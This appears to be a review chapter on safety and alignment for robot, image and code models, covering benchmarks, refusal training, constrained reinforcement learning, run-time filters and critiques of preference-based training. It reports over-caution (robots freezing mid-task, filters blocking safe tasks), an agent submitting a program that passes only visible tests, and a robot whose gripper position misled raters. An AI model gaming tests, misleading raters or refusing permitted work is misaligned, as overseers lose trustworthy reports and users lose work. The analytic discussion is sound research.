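On the tabletop benchmark, 15 of the 18 policies succeeded more than 90% of the time, but 18% to 28% of these policies' rollouts broke at least one limit. On the kitchen benchmark, 38% to 56% of the successful rollouts broke at least one. Policies that succeeded more often weren't necessarily safer. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 had the highest success rate in the kitchen (81.9%), and GigaWorld-Policy-0.1 succeeded about half as often (43.1%), but both stayed within the limits in about half of their rollouts.

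A yes-or-no check treats a contact of 201 newtons the same as one of 500. Fan and colleagues therefore also compute how far a rollout went past each limit:

depth = (peak value − limit) / (severe value − limit), but at least 0 and at most 1

The severe value is usually twice the limit. Suppose a robot carries a full cup to a shelf, nudges a salt shaker, tilts the cup and bumps the shelf:

| | Peak value | Limit | Severe value | Depth |
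| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Salt shaker moved | 4 mm | 5 mm | 10 mm | 0 |
| Cup tilted | 21° | 15° | 30° | 6/15 = 0.40 |
| Shelf bumped | 260 N | 200 N | 400 N | 60/200 = 0.30 |

The severity of the rollout is the largest of these, 0.40. If the robot had hit the shelf with 500 newtons, the severity would have been 1. The formula puts different kinds of violation on one scale, but a tilt and a bump with the same depth needn't be equally harmful. It also doesn't account for this robot breaking two limits.

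The benchmark is better for comparing policies than for estimating how dangerous they are, because the percentages depend heavily on the limits. On average, 49% of kitchen rollouts were safe with a force limit of 200 newtons, but 77% would have been safe with a limit of 500 and 26% with a limit of 100. Most force violations were very brief, and simulators calculate brief impacts poorly. When the researchers counted only force violations that lasted at least a tenth of a second, 26% to 46% of successful kitchen rollouts still broke a limit. In one task, moving an object from a drawer to the counter, every success by every policy was unsafe, so the task or the limits may be at fault.

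A small test on a real arm showed the same kind of problem. In 4 of 26 successful attempts, the object slipped or fell too early but still landed in the box.

### Doing the wrong task well

*HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains pairs of tasks that need nearly the same movement, but the robot should do only one of them. In one pair, the robot places a power bank on a tray or on a stove. In another, it inserts an object into a harmless slot or an electrical socket. The seven kinds of hazard draw on a Google DeepMind report and ISO 13482, a safety standard for personal care robots.

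The researchers trained four policies only on demonstrations of safe tasks. As the policies got better at these, they also got better at the dangerous versions. By the end of training, π0, a policy from Physical Intelligence, completed 36% of the safe tasks and 33% of the dangerous ones in simulation. This isn't surprising, since its training included no instructions that it should refuse, but it means that ordinary progress in robot skill also makes robots better at causing harm.

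A robot may complete few dangerous tasks because it tries and fails, rather than because it refuses. For example, it may carry a metal object to a socket and narrowly miss. Chen and colleagues therefore also recorded whether the robot reached a position just before the irreversible step. π0 did so in 61% of the dangerous tasks, almost twice as often as it completed them.

They then taught the policies to refuse. A program generated demonstrations in which the robot receives a dangerous instruction, approaches the objects and returns to its resting position before the irreversible step. The training mixed these equally with demonstrations of safe tasks. On a real arm, with harmless stand-ins and a soft mannequin for the baby, π0 completed the following shares of tasks:

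| Task | Safe version, before | Dangerous version, before | Safe version, after | Dangerous version, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hand something to a baby | 89% | 82% | 83% | 0% |
| Insert something into an outlet | 33% | 25% | 33% | 1% |
| Discard a cigarette | 37% | 33% | 55% | 0% |
| Mix cleaning products | 29% | 17% | 31% | 1% |
| Throw away valuables | 42% | 41% | 35% | 0% |
| Average | 46.0% | 39.6% | 47.4% | 0.4% |

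Refusal training nearly eliminated these dangerous actions, with little loss of performance on the safe tasks. It's less clear that the robot learned what danger is. In simulation, it reliably avoided sockets and stoves, and most of the remaining failures were in pairs of tasks that look alike, such as handing different objects to a baby. The robot may have learned to recognize certain objects and instructions, which would help less with a new hazard.

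### Why stopping can be dangerous

The nearest robot equivalent to a chatbot's refusal is staying still. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboShackles*, trained a robot model called WoG to do this in hazardous scenes. They couldn't ethically film robots injuring people, so they used image and video generators to add hazards, such as a knife beside a hand, to ordinary robot recordings. After this training, the share of hazardous test scenes in which WoG planned some movement fell from 98.9% to 9.7%. Its performance on ordinary tasks also fell, from 73.7% to 64.1% on one set of simulated tests.

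This test counts any movement as unsafe, even one that would take the knife away from the hand. Staying still is usually sensible if the robot hasn't started yet, but stopping halfway through a task can cause harm. If a robot freezes while pouring boiling water, the water keeps flowing. If it stops with a pan of oil on a lit burner, the oil keeps heating. Cutting the power to its motors could make it drop whatever it is carrying.

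Physical contact with a person is a clear case. According to Fan and colleagues, ISO/TS 15066 allows about twice as much force in brief contact as in sustained contact. A robot that bumps someone's hand and moves on makes brief contact. If it stops with the hand trapped against a table, the contact becomes sustained, and the safe response is to back away or let go.

A robot therefore needs a safe way to stop at each stage of a task, which might mean setting down the pan and turning off the burner. The refusals in *HazardArena* partly meet this need because the robot returns to its resting position, but they all happen before the dangerous step. Yin and colleagues plan to collect examples of robots making a hazardous situation safe, which would be better training data than examples of robots only staying still.

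### Safety as one more preference

The simplest way to train for safety is to treat it as another quality of a good rollout. Fan and colleagues had π0.5, the successor to π0, attempt simulated tabletop tasks 1,600 times. From these rollouts they built 607 pairs. The two rollouts in each pair started from the same position and both succeeded, but only one was safe, and DPO used that one as the winner.

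The share of safe rollouts rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, averaged over three training runs, while the success rate fell from 99.5% to 98.7%. Safety improved in all three runs, but the size of the gain is uncertain because each run had only 200 test attempts. In the main benchmark, π0.5 was safe in 75.5% of rollouts on the same group of tasks, perhaps because the starting positions were different.

This approach takes few resources, and it can teach a distinction that a success score misses. But it needs safe successes to learn from, and the drawer task had none. It also doesn't set a maximum level of risk. GRAPE's safety-trained policy, for example, still collided with something in about 30% of its real-world attempts.

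Developers who use reinforcement learning can instead subtract a penalty from the reward:

total = reward − λ · safety cost

Suppose a quick route earns a reward of 1.0 with a safety penalty of 0.3, a careful route earns 0.8 with no penalty, and each route's total is its reward minus λ times its penalty. With λ at 0.5, the quick route scores higher, 0.85 to 0.80. With λ at 1, the careful route scores higher, 0.80 to 0.70. If λ is 10 and even the most careful route has a penalty of 0.1, that route's total is −0.2, and a robot that never moves does better with zero. Developers have to set λ high enough to discourage unsafe routes but low enough that the robot still acts, and the right value can differ from task to task.

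### Safety as a limit

Constrained reinforcement learning replaces the fixed penalty with a limit:

maximize average reward, subject to average safety cost ≤ d

Training then adjusts λ automatically. *SafeDojo* (2026) gives a simple rule for this:

new λ = max(0, old λ + 0.05 · (average cost − d))

With the cost limit d at 0.2, an average cost of 0.6 raises the penalty weight λ by 0.02, so the next update penalizes unsafe behaviour more. Once the average cost drops below 0.2, λ falls and training puts more weight on the task again. Developers therefore choose how much risk to accept instead of guessing which penalty will achieve it.

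*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to robots that move around simulated homes. The cost rises when a robot gets stuck in a corner, damages fragile things near its target, makes a knife fall off a table or touches a hot stove. The table compares SafeVLA with FLaRe, an earlier reinforcement learning method, and with a version of FLaRe that includes safety in the reward. Each cell gives the success rate and then the average cost per attempt.

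| Task | FLaRe | FLaRe with safety in the reward | SafeVLA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Find an object | 82%, 12.4 | 75%, 4.8 | 87%, 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91%, 7.1 | 92%, 7.5 | 93%, 0.4 |
| Find and fetch an object | 61%, 43.4 | 45%, 18.2 | 64%, 8.1 |

SafeVLA had the lowest safety cost and the highest success rate on every task, so at least here the limit worked much better than the reward penalty. A robot fetching an object still incurred an average cost of 8.1 per attempt. The method also limits only the average cost, which is the same for a hundred attempts with a cost of 1 each as for ninety-nine without a violation and one with a cost of 100, although that one attempt might seriously injure someone.

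Another problem is that a general penalty can make the robot timid even when nothing is nearby. Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, tried to fix this by training for safety only in states where the robot is in danger. Their method starts from a safety margin ℓ(s), which is negative if the robot is breaking a safety rule in state s. The value of a state is the best worst-case margin that the robot can still achieve from there. Without the paper's discount for later times, this is

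V(s) = max over policies of (min over time of ℓ(s_t))

Suppose the margin is the distance to a wall. A robot 30 cm from the wall has a positive margin, but if it is driving towards the wall and needs 40 cm to brake or turn, its value is already negative. The same reasoning applies to dangerous stops, because stopping, like any other action, may or may not lead somewhere safe.

A network learns Q(s, a), an estimate of this value when the robot takes action a. The training loss for the policy then depends on the state:

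loss = task loss if Q(s, a) > δ, otherwise −β · Q(s, a)

Here δ is a small buffer and β sets the strength of the safety training. The policy learns only about the task in safe states and only how to get back to safety in dangerous ones. A vision-language model provides the margins during training by assessing images, for instance by how close the nearest obstacle is.

The next table counts an attempt as a success only if the robot reached its goal without any violations, so SafeVLA's success rates are lower than in the previous table. Each cell again gives the success rate, then the average cost. VisionCBF is a run-time filter.

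| Simulated task | SafeVLA | VisionCBF | ShieldVLA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steer a simple car | 22%, 2.7 | 18%, 1.3 | 32%, 1.3 |
| Drive a small robot indoors | 34%, 14.6 | 38%, 12.1 | 54%, 6.9 |
| Navigate a home | 59%, 1.8 | 24%, 1.2 | 68%, 1.4 |
| Fetch an object in a home | 34%, 9.0 | 18%, 6.3 | 49%, 5.5 |
| Reach past an obstacle with an arm | 34%, 13.4 | 29%, 6.8 | 45%, 3.5 |

ShieldVLA beat SafeVLA on both measures in all five tasks. Another experiment supports the idea that switching between the two losses matters. On the indoor driving task, Tayal and Nambi kept the same Q but used it as a general penalty. The cost rose only slightly, to 7.8, while success fell from 54% to 33%.

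The vision-language model's graded judgments also prevented some over-caution. When the signal registered only collisions, the average cost on this task dropped to 2.8, but the success rate was just 31%. Whether the lower cost justifies the lower success rate depends on what the robot might hit.

ShieldVLA still doesn't guarantee safety, because Q is a learned estimate and can be wrong about states the robot has rarely visited. The robot also has to get close to danger during training to learn where danger begins. *SafeDojo* makes this less risky by training inside a video model that predicts the results of the robot's movements, so collisions during training cause no damage. But its limit of 0.2 applies to the average predicted chance of contact over the 16 riskiest steps of an attempt, so a policy could meet that limit and still be quite likely to hit something.

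### Filtering movements at run time

A run-time filter leaves the policy alone and corrects its movements just before the robot makes them. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, built one called AEGIS. A vision-language model names the obstacle most likely to be in the way, and depth cameras locate it. The software then fits one ellipsoid around the obstacle and another around the gripper. If h is the gap between them, the filter picks the movement closest to the policy's choice that satisfies

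rate of change of h ≥ −10 · h

When the gap is 5 cm, the gripper can approach the obstacle at up to 50 cm per second. At 1 cm the limit is 10 cm per second, and at zero the gripper can't get any closer. Movements that already obey the rule stay unchanged.

AEGIS works with existing policies without retraining, and its filtering step takes less than a millisecond. In a simulated test with obstacles, it raised the share of 1,600 attempts without collisions from 17% to 69%. Success rose from 58% to 68%, partly because the robot knocked over fewer things that then got in its way. On the longest tasks, though, success fell from 54% to 46%. The filter can push the arm into positions that were rare in training, such as unusually high ones, and the policy may then fail to recover.

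Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper can't hit the obstacle, provided the two ellipsoids completely enclose them. Collisions still happened in 31% of attempts because the model sometimes picked the wrong obstacle or misjudged its position or size. The rule also covers only the gripper, so the robot's elbow can hit something. The proof is valid, but most of the uncertainty now lies in the cameras and the software that interprets their images rather than in the policy.

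Filters can also be too restrictive. In home navigation, VisionCBF had the lowest penalty for unsafe behavior of the three methods, but it succeeded only 24% of the time, compared with 68% for ShieldVLA.

A filter can also check the task itself. Chen and colleagues used a vision-language model to examine the instruction and scene, and to hold the robot still if it classified the task as dangerous. The filter caught every electrical, fire and privacy hazard, but blocked a third of the safe tasks in the fire category. It missed every hazard to property, such as throwing away a wallet. Refusal training had trouble with pairs that look alike, so using both methods would probably catch more than either alone.

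*SafeDojo* compared AEGIS, SafeVLA and its own method using the same starting policy. When obstacles were near the target, its method's rate of completing tasks without a collision was 8.25 percentage points higher than the best rival's. When obstacles were farther from the target along the robot's path, a layout the method hadn't trained on, it only roughly matched the best conventional reinforcement learning method.

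Developers can combine these approaches. Preferences are well suited to choosing between acceptable ways of doing a task, such as a quick one and a gentle one. Preventing serious injury calls for a limit, ideally with a filter as a backup for situations the training didn't cover. A policy trained to avoid obstacles also needs fewer corrections from the filter and is less likely to end up in unfamiliar positions.

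### Rooms without people

Most of these results come from simulated rooms with no people in them. *SafeVLA-Bench* applies a single force limit of 200 newtons to contact with furniture and objects, whereas ISO/TS 15066 sets different limits for different parts of the human body. A push that leaves a cabinet undamaged could badly hurt a child's face. Fan and colleagues say their limits aren't thresholds for certifying real robots.

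The safety score also leaves out the robot's speed because the recordings don't include how close a person is. A fast swing of the arm that is harmless in an empty kitchen could injure a toddler standing nearby. Scoring burns and actual spills would require further measurements.

People also move and react. Someone may reach in to help a robot that is struggling with a jar, or jump back from the robot into a hot stove. Hu and colleagues list fast-moving obstacles as an unsolved problem for AEGIS. The mannequin in Chen and colleagues' experiment couldn't grab the knife, and the people in *RoboShackles* are synthetic images that can't respond to what the robot does.

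Developers could add simulated people and run many more tests than would be safe with volunteers. But the results would depend on how accurately the simulation modelled human behaviour, including any tendency to take more risks around a robot once people trust it. Tests with real people would still have to start with slow movements and low forces, and they would reveal little about rare accidents at full speed.

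## Is satisfying preferences the right aim for these systems?

The argument for aiming to satisfy preferences has three premises: people's choices reveal what they want, the system should provide what they want, and a single score can represent it. If all three hold, a model trained to raise a score fitted to people's choices will give people what it should.

Developers seldom state this argument, but their methods rely on it. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) traces RLHF and DPO to revealed preference theory, the view in economics that choices show what people prefer. It also annotates 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. Most of them never define values and instead use preferences as a stand-in.

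Each premise has some support. Few people could define "helpful", but most can rank ten answers by helpfulness, and *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that a model can learn from such rankings without a definition. Giving users what they want also keeps developers from imposing their own ideas of a good picture or a tidy kitchen. The single score has support from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who proved that numbers can represent a person's preferences if those preferences obey certain axioms of rationality. One important axiom requires the person to be able to compare any two options.

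### Six things a robot could follow

"What a person wants" can mean several things. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six possible goals for an AI system. The accompanying table applies them to an invented case in which a host tells a robot to clear the table while a nervous visitor is still sitting at it.

| Goal | What the robot does |
| --- | --- |
| Instructions | Clears everything, including the visitor's half-full plate |
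| Expressed intentions | Takes only the finished plates |
| Revealed preferences | Moves as fast as the householder usually chooses |
| Informed preferences | Moves as fast as the householder would choose after learning that the visitor is afraid |
| Interests | Moves at whatever speed is best for the householder, who may need a calm meal |
| Values | Does what it morally ought to do, as the householder or society defines it |

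Gabriel finds problems with aligning systems to instructions, intentions or preferences. Following instructions too literally can cause harm, as when King Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and could no longer eat. Intentions can be misinformed or malicious. Data on revealed preferences are easy to get, but many different goals could explain the same behaviour, and everyday behaviour is a poor guide to what people would want in an emergency. People also choose things that harm them, and some of their preferences are about how other people should live. People who have had few opportunities may want very little because they have stopped hoping for more.

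*Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that preferences partly form while people use a system. User satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that a system respects its users, since the system may have shaped what they want. If an image generator showed people only glossy pictures, they might come to like gloss and rate its pictures higher.

The aims further down the table avoid some of these problems. Informed preferences remove mistakes that come from ignorance, but a well-informed person can still want to hurt someone. Acting in a person's interests rules out self-harm, but stealing can be in someone's interest. Gabriel favours values, because a moral principle can combine a person's wishes with limits, as in John Stuart Mill's rule that people may do as they like unless they harm others. That leaves open which values to use and who chooses them. *What are human values, and how do we align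 AI to them?* (2024) also criticizes Gabriel's definition of values as too vague to put into practice.

### Norms for a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences shouldn't be the target at all. A preference ranks two options but leaves out the reasons. Two people may both prefer picture A, one for its accuracy and the other for its colours, and then disagree about the next pair. A model that learns only the ranking can't predict how either person's taste extends to new pictures.

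"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes that, instead of aiming to satisfy preferences, each system should follow standards suited to its role, negotiated by the people it affects. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. By the same reasoning, an image generator for field guides should draw animals accurately, and a code generator for a company should write code that the company can maintain.

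This would change training less than it might seem. Raters who judge how well a robot achieves its goal are already judging whether its behaviour is good of its kind, rather than what they would want for themselves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that many current methods work this way and that developers describe them badly. A developer could keep DPO and change the question from "Which picture do you like better?" to "Which picture would be better in a field guide?" Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also accept a single score for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries, where people willingly trade quality against cost.

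The best-known defence of satisfying preferences comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In his *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the machine's only objective is to realize human preferences, but it starts out uncertain what they are and treats human behaviour as evidence. His book *Human Compatible* calls these preferences "all-encompassing", meaning they cover everything a person might care about, now or far in the future. A click on the prettier picture is then only one piece of evidence among many. A machine that is unsure what people want also has reason to avoid changes nobody asked for and to let people switch it off.

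This is a good answer to the complaint that preferences leave out values, since Russell counts values as part of preferences. But it supports satisfying preferences as an aim much more strongly than it supports the usual training. DPO on a fixed set of pairs provides no way to ask the illustrator what the picture is for, or to treat her click as uncertain evidence of a deeper wish. Russell also lists changing preferences and conflicts between people as open problems.

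Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, argues that a person's life goes better when it satisfies the preferences they can form from accurate information and careful judgement. This theory is more usable than one that requires complete information or unlimited powers of reasoning, which nobody has. But it covers only what is good for the person with the preferences, so it doesn't settle what a system owes to anyone else.

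Defenders of preferences can also ask who writes the norms. The ordinary standards for a good photograph would count against someone who wants a bleak, blurry picture of a birthday party, so a system's role can become an excuse for overruling users. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would base the norms on what the affected people negotiate, or on what they would agree to if they negotiated. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) objects that people with bad values can negotiate bad norms, and calls for minimum standards that aren't open to negotiation, though someone still has to choose those standards.

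Role norms seem most useful when an output has a practical purpose, such as identifying a beetle, and they add much less when the user just wants a picture to hang on the wall.

### An illustrator, a programmer and a householder

Suppose an illustrator needs a picture of a beetle with seven spots. The image generator shows her two thumbnails, and she clicks on the prettier one, which has nine. She wanted the one with seven and would have chosen it if she had counted the spots. The premise that choices reveal what people want fails here. The other two premises hold, because the system should give her the picture she wanted, and a score could easily rank it first.

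Thoma (2020) argues in *In defence of revealed preference theory* that the theory survives if it takes some account of people's beliefs when it describes the options they are choosing between. A defender could then say that the illustrator's choice did reveal a preference, for the prettier of two beetles she thought were correct, and that the developer was wrong to record it as a choice between a correct beetle and a wrong one.

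That is right, but a training set usually contains only the two pictures and the click, not what the illustrator believed about them. Fumagalli describes a stricter approach, from the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, which counts one option as better only if people never choose the other when both are available. If the choice changes with the setting, the approach does not rank the options unless one of the choices was a demonstrable mistake. The illustrator's choice was such a mistake, because she asked for seven spots in her brief. A developer could catch many such mistakes by showing the brief beside larger pictures, or by recording which picture she finally published.

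People who rate robot behaviour can make similar mistakes. In a human study, *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) found that changing what people believed about an agent's abilities changed which behaviour they preferred. Someone who expects a skilled robot may prefer the short route past a vase. If the trained robot is clumsy, it will have learned from their choice to take a route they would not have wanted a clumsy robot to take.

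Suppose a programmer prefers a dense one-line function to a clear eight-line version. He has read both, both work, and he likes short code. He also knows that the colleague taking over the project next month won't be able to follow the one-line version. His choice accurately reflects what he wants, and a single score can represent it. But the premise that the system should give him what he wants fails here. More information wouldn't help, since he already knows about the colleague.

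Whether a code model should aim to satisfy its user's preferences depends on how the code will be used. If a user is writing a script that only he will use and then delete, his taste is a good guide. In a shared project, a good code generator should write maintainable functions even if the user doesn't care, much as a good builder labels the fuse box whether or not the current owner wants it.

The householder prefers a fast robot, but its speed frightens a visitor. If he knows this and doesn't mind, the premise that the system should provide what he wants fails again. The failure is more serious here because the visitor is afraid, whereas the maintainer is only inconvenienced.

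But suppose he does mind. He rated the robot's movements on ordinary evenings, when he was alone and liked it fast. Then the problem is the single score, which has one weight for speed even though he prefers different speeds when he is alone and when he has guests. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. Preference training improves welfare when the objective is stable, but fixing one set of weights makes a model less flexible when objectives vary. A score that also accounts for who is in the room would solve this version of the problem.

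The householder may be unable to compare the three minutes a fast robot saves with the fear it causes a friend. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a preferential gap, which is different from finding two options equally good. If he found them equally good, making the fast robot a few seconds faster should settle the matter. If he is still undecided after that, no pair of scores can represent his preferences. Under the Bradley-Terry model, equal scores mean that he picks each option half the time, and any improvement to one should push its share above half. Raters who have to pick a winner will still produce data, and the reward model will derive a precise exchange rate between minutes and fear from it, despite their indecision.

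### People whom nobody asked

The maintainer and the visitor are both third parties. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) asks whether only the user's preferences and well-being should count, or also other people's. By default, pairwise comparison counts only the preferences of the people who do the comparing.

In the dinner example, a fast robot might be worth 2 points more to the householder than a slow one, but 6 points less to the visitor. Training on the householder's choices would make the robot fast, leaving the two of them 4 points worse off in total. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) calls effects like these "alignment externalities". It compares each person's welfare under the trained model with their welfare under the model that would be best for everyone together. Some people gain from the difference, while others lose.

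Letting the visitor rate the robot too doesn't solve the problem, because comparisons don't reveal the 2 and the 6. If the householder picks the fast robot 95% of the time and the visitor picks the slow one 95% of the time, each has a score gap of about 2.9, which measures how consistently they choose, not how much is at stake. Pooling the votes doesn't help either. If three people in the household all choose like the householder and there is one visitor, the fast robot wins 72.5% of comparisons. If the robot moved fast half the time before training, the best policy with β at 0.5 moves fast about 87% of the time, so the robot frightens the visitor more often than before, even though she voted.

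Both the choice of raters and the way their preferences are combined matter. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that a reward model trained on the pooled labels of an unrepresentative group optimizes an implicit rule for combining preferences rather than society's preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest choosing raters from the people most directly affected, who also tend to know most about the harm, or even giving all the weight to whoever objects most strongly.

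Extra raters can also cause problems, because they may have preferences about other people's conduct, the kind that worried Gabriel. The visitor may think nobody should own a household robot, and a neighbour may dislike the pictures someone makes at home. It would be better to ask the visitor whether the movement frightened her than which robot she prefers.

Giving affected people a veto protects them more than giving them a vote. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine asking users whether they would enjoy a language model that can reproduce copyrighted stories. Most say yes, but the copyright holders could have the right to refuse. The same idea fits a person in a photograph or the owner of a voice, whose refusal should stand even if a thousand users are happy with the result. A veto works much less well when nobody knows who will be affected. The person who will maintain a piece of generated code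 may not have been hired yet, and if every passer-by in a street scene had a veto, hardly anyone could publish street scenes.

Rules can protect people who are unknown in advance. For example, a robot might have to slow down within two metres of anyone. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues for prohibitions because "better" mixes accuracy, tone, safety and many other qualities whose weights change with the situation, so no finite list of examples can specify it. "Don't move fast near people" is much easier to state and check. But rules are proxies too. A robot that stays just outside the two-metre limit may still be frightening, and a limit on function length could produce many tiny functions that are even harder to follow.

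Some of these rules already exist as law. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) proposes using legal rules and principles as standards for AI, alongside other methods. This has an advantage, because legislatures and courts have at least some claim to speak for people who never used the product. The law is most useful for serious harms, such as the sexualized images that Grok produced, and it does little to help the maintainer, since writing confusing code is legal almost everywhere.

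Which remedy makes sense depends on who is affected and how badly. Whether a system may clone a voice should depend on the speaker's consent, and a rule should limit a robot's force. For the dense function, including a few maintainers among the raters would probably be enough. Where an output affects almost nobody except the user, as with a picture for their bedroom wall, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see little need for everyone to agree, so the system can follow the user's preference.

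### Honest pictures, programs and movements

Honesty was one of the three original goals for chatbots, along with helpfulness and harmlessness. It is the hardest to carry over to other kinds of models, because a chatbot makes statements that can be false, and it's less obvious what statement a picture makes.

On August 9, 1997, the British newspaper *The Mirror* printed a front-page photo of Princess Diana and Dodi Fayed apparently about to kiss. In the original, Fayed was facing a different direction. Oxford University Press' *How pictures can lie* (2019) argues that this was a lie, at least on a broad understanding of the word. Theorists disagree about whether pictures can lie, but in an experiment with 623 people, ordinary usage seemed to allow it (Viebahn and Wiegmann, *An empirical perspective on pictorial lies*, 2023).

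Batori (2018) points out in *Photographic Manipulation and Photographic Deception* that a manipulated photograph needn't deceive anyone and that an unmanipulated one can. Lewerentz and Viebahn (2023) likewise explain in *Truth and directness in pictorial assertion* how someone can use an accurate, unedited picture to assert something false. For example, a hotel could advertise its beach with a genuine photograph of a different beach.

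Honesty therefore depends on what someone uses the picture to claim. The same generated photo of a flood is fine in a novel but deceptive in a news report, so a score computed from the prompt and the picture can't measure honesty, just as it can't measure consent. A label saying that AI made the picture helps more, because it stays with the picture and corrects the most likely false belief, that the picture is a real photograph.

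It is also hard to express doubt in a picture. A chatbot asked what a village looked like in 1900 can answer that the colour of the roofs is uncertain, but a realistic colour picture has to show them in some colour. The image generator could offer several versions with different roofs, but each would look equally certain, so the uncertainty has to go into a caption.

Programs contain names, comments and messages for people to read, and these can be false even though the instructions themselves are neither true nor false. A function called `encrypt_password` may store the password unchanged, or a screen may show "Backup complete" when the program has copied nothing. Honesty applies to this text almost exactly as it does to a chatbot's answers, and a unit test that checks only the output will usually miss false statements in it.

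Submitting a program can also be a claim. The earlier leap-year program that returned yes only for 2024 passed its visible tests, and an agent that submits it as a solution implies that it works for other years. An agent that submits the program that mishandled century years implies the same, though perhaps in good faith. An agent could be honest about a partial solution by saying which cases it doesn't handle.

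Movements can mislead people as well. *How pictures can lie* gives the example of someone who packs their bags and leaves the house to make the neighbours think they are going on a journey. Similarly, a robot could slow down and turn aside, as if to let a visitor pass, and then cut in front of her. Even if nobody can say whether the robot meant anything, she has good reason to complain that its movement misled her, and it is useful for developers to train robots to move in ways that people predict correctly.

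The word "deception" fits less well for the simulated robot that held its gripper in front of the camera and only seemed to grasp an object. The raters did form a false belief, but training would have favoured that position simply because it earned a higher score, and there is no evidence from the experiment that the robot had any model of what the raters believed. "Misleading" describes the result without assuming an intention to deceive.

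When a robot grips a cup in an empty kitchen, its grip can be too weak or too strong, but honesty doesn't apply because there is nobody to inform or mislead. If the robot then turns on a green light to report that the cup is clean, that report can be wrong, just as a sentence can.
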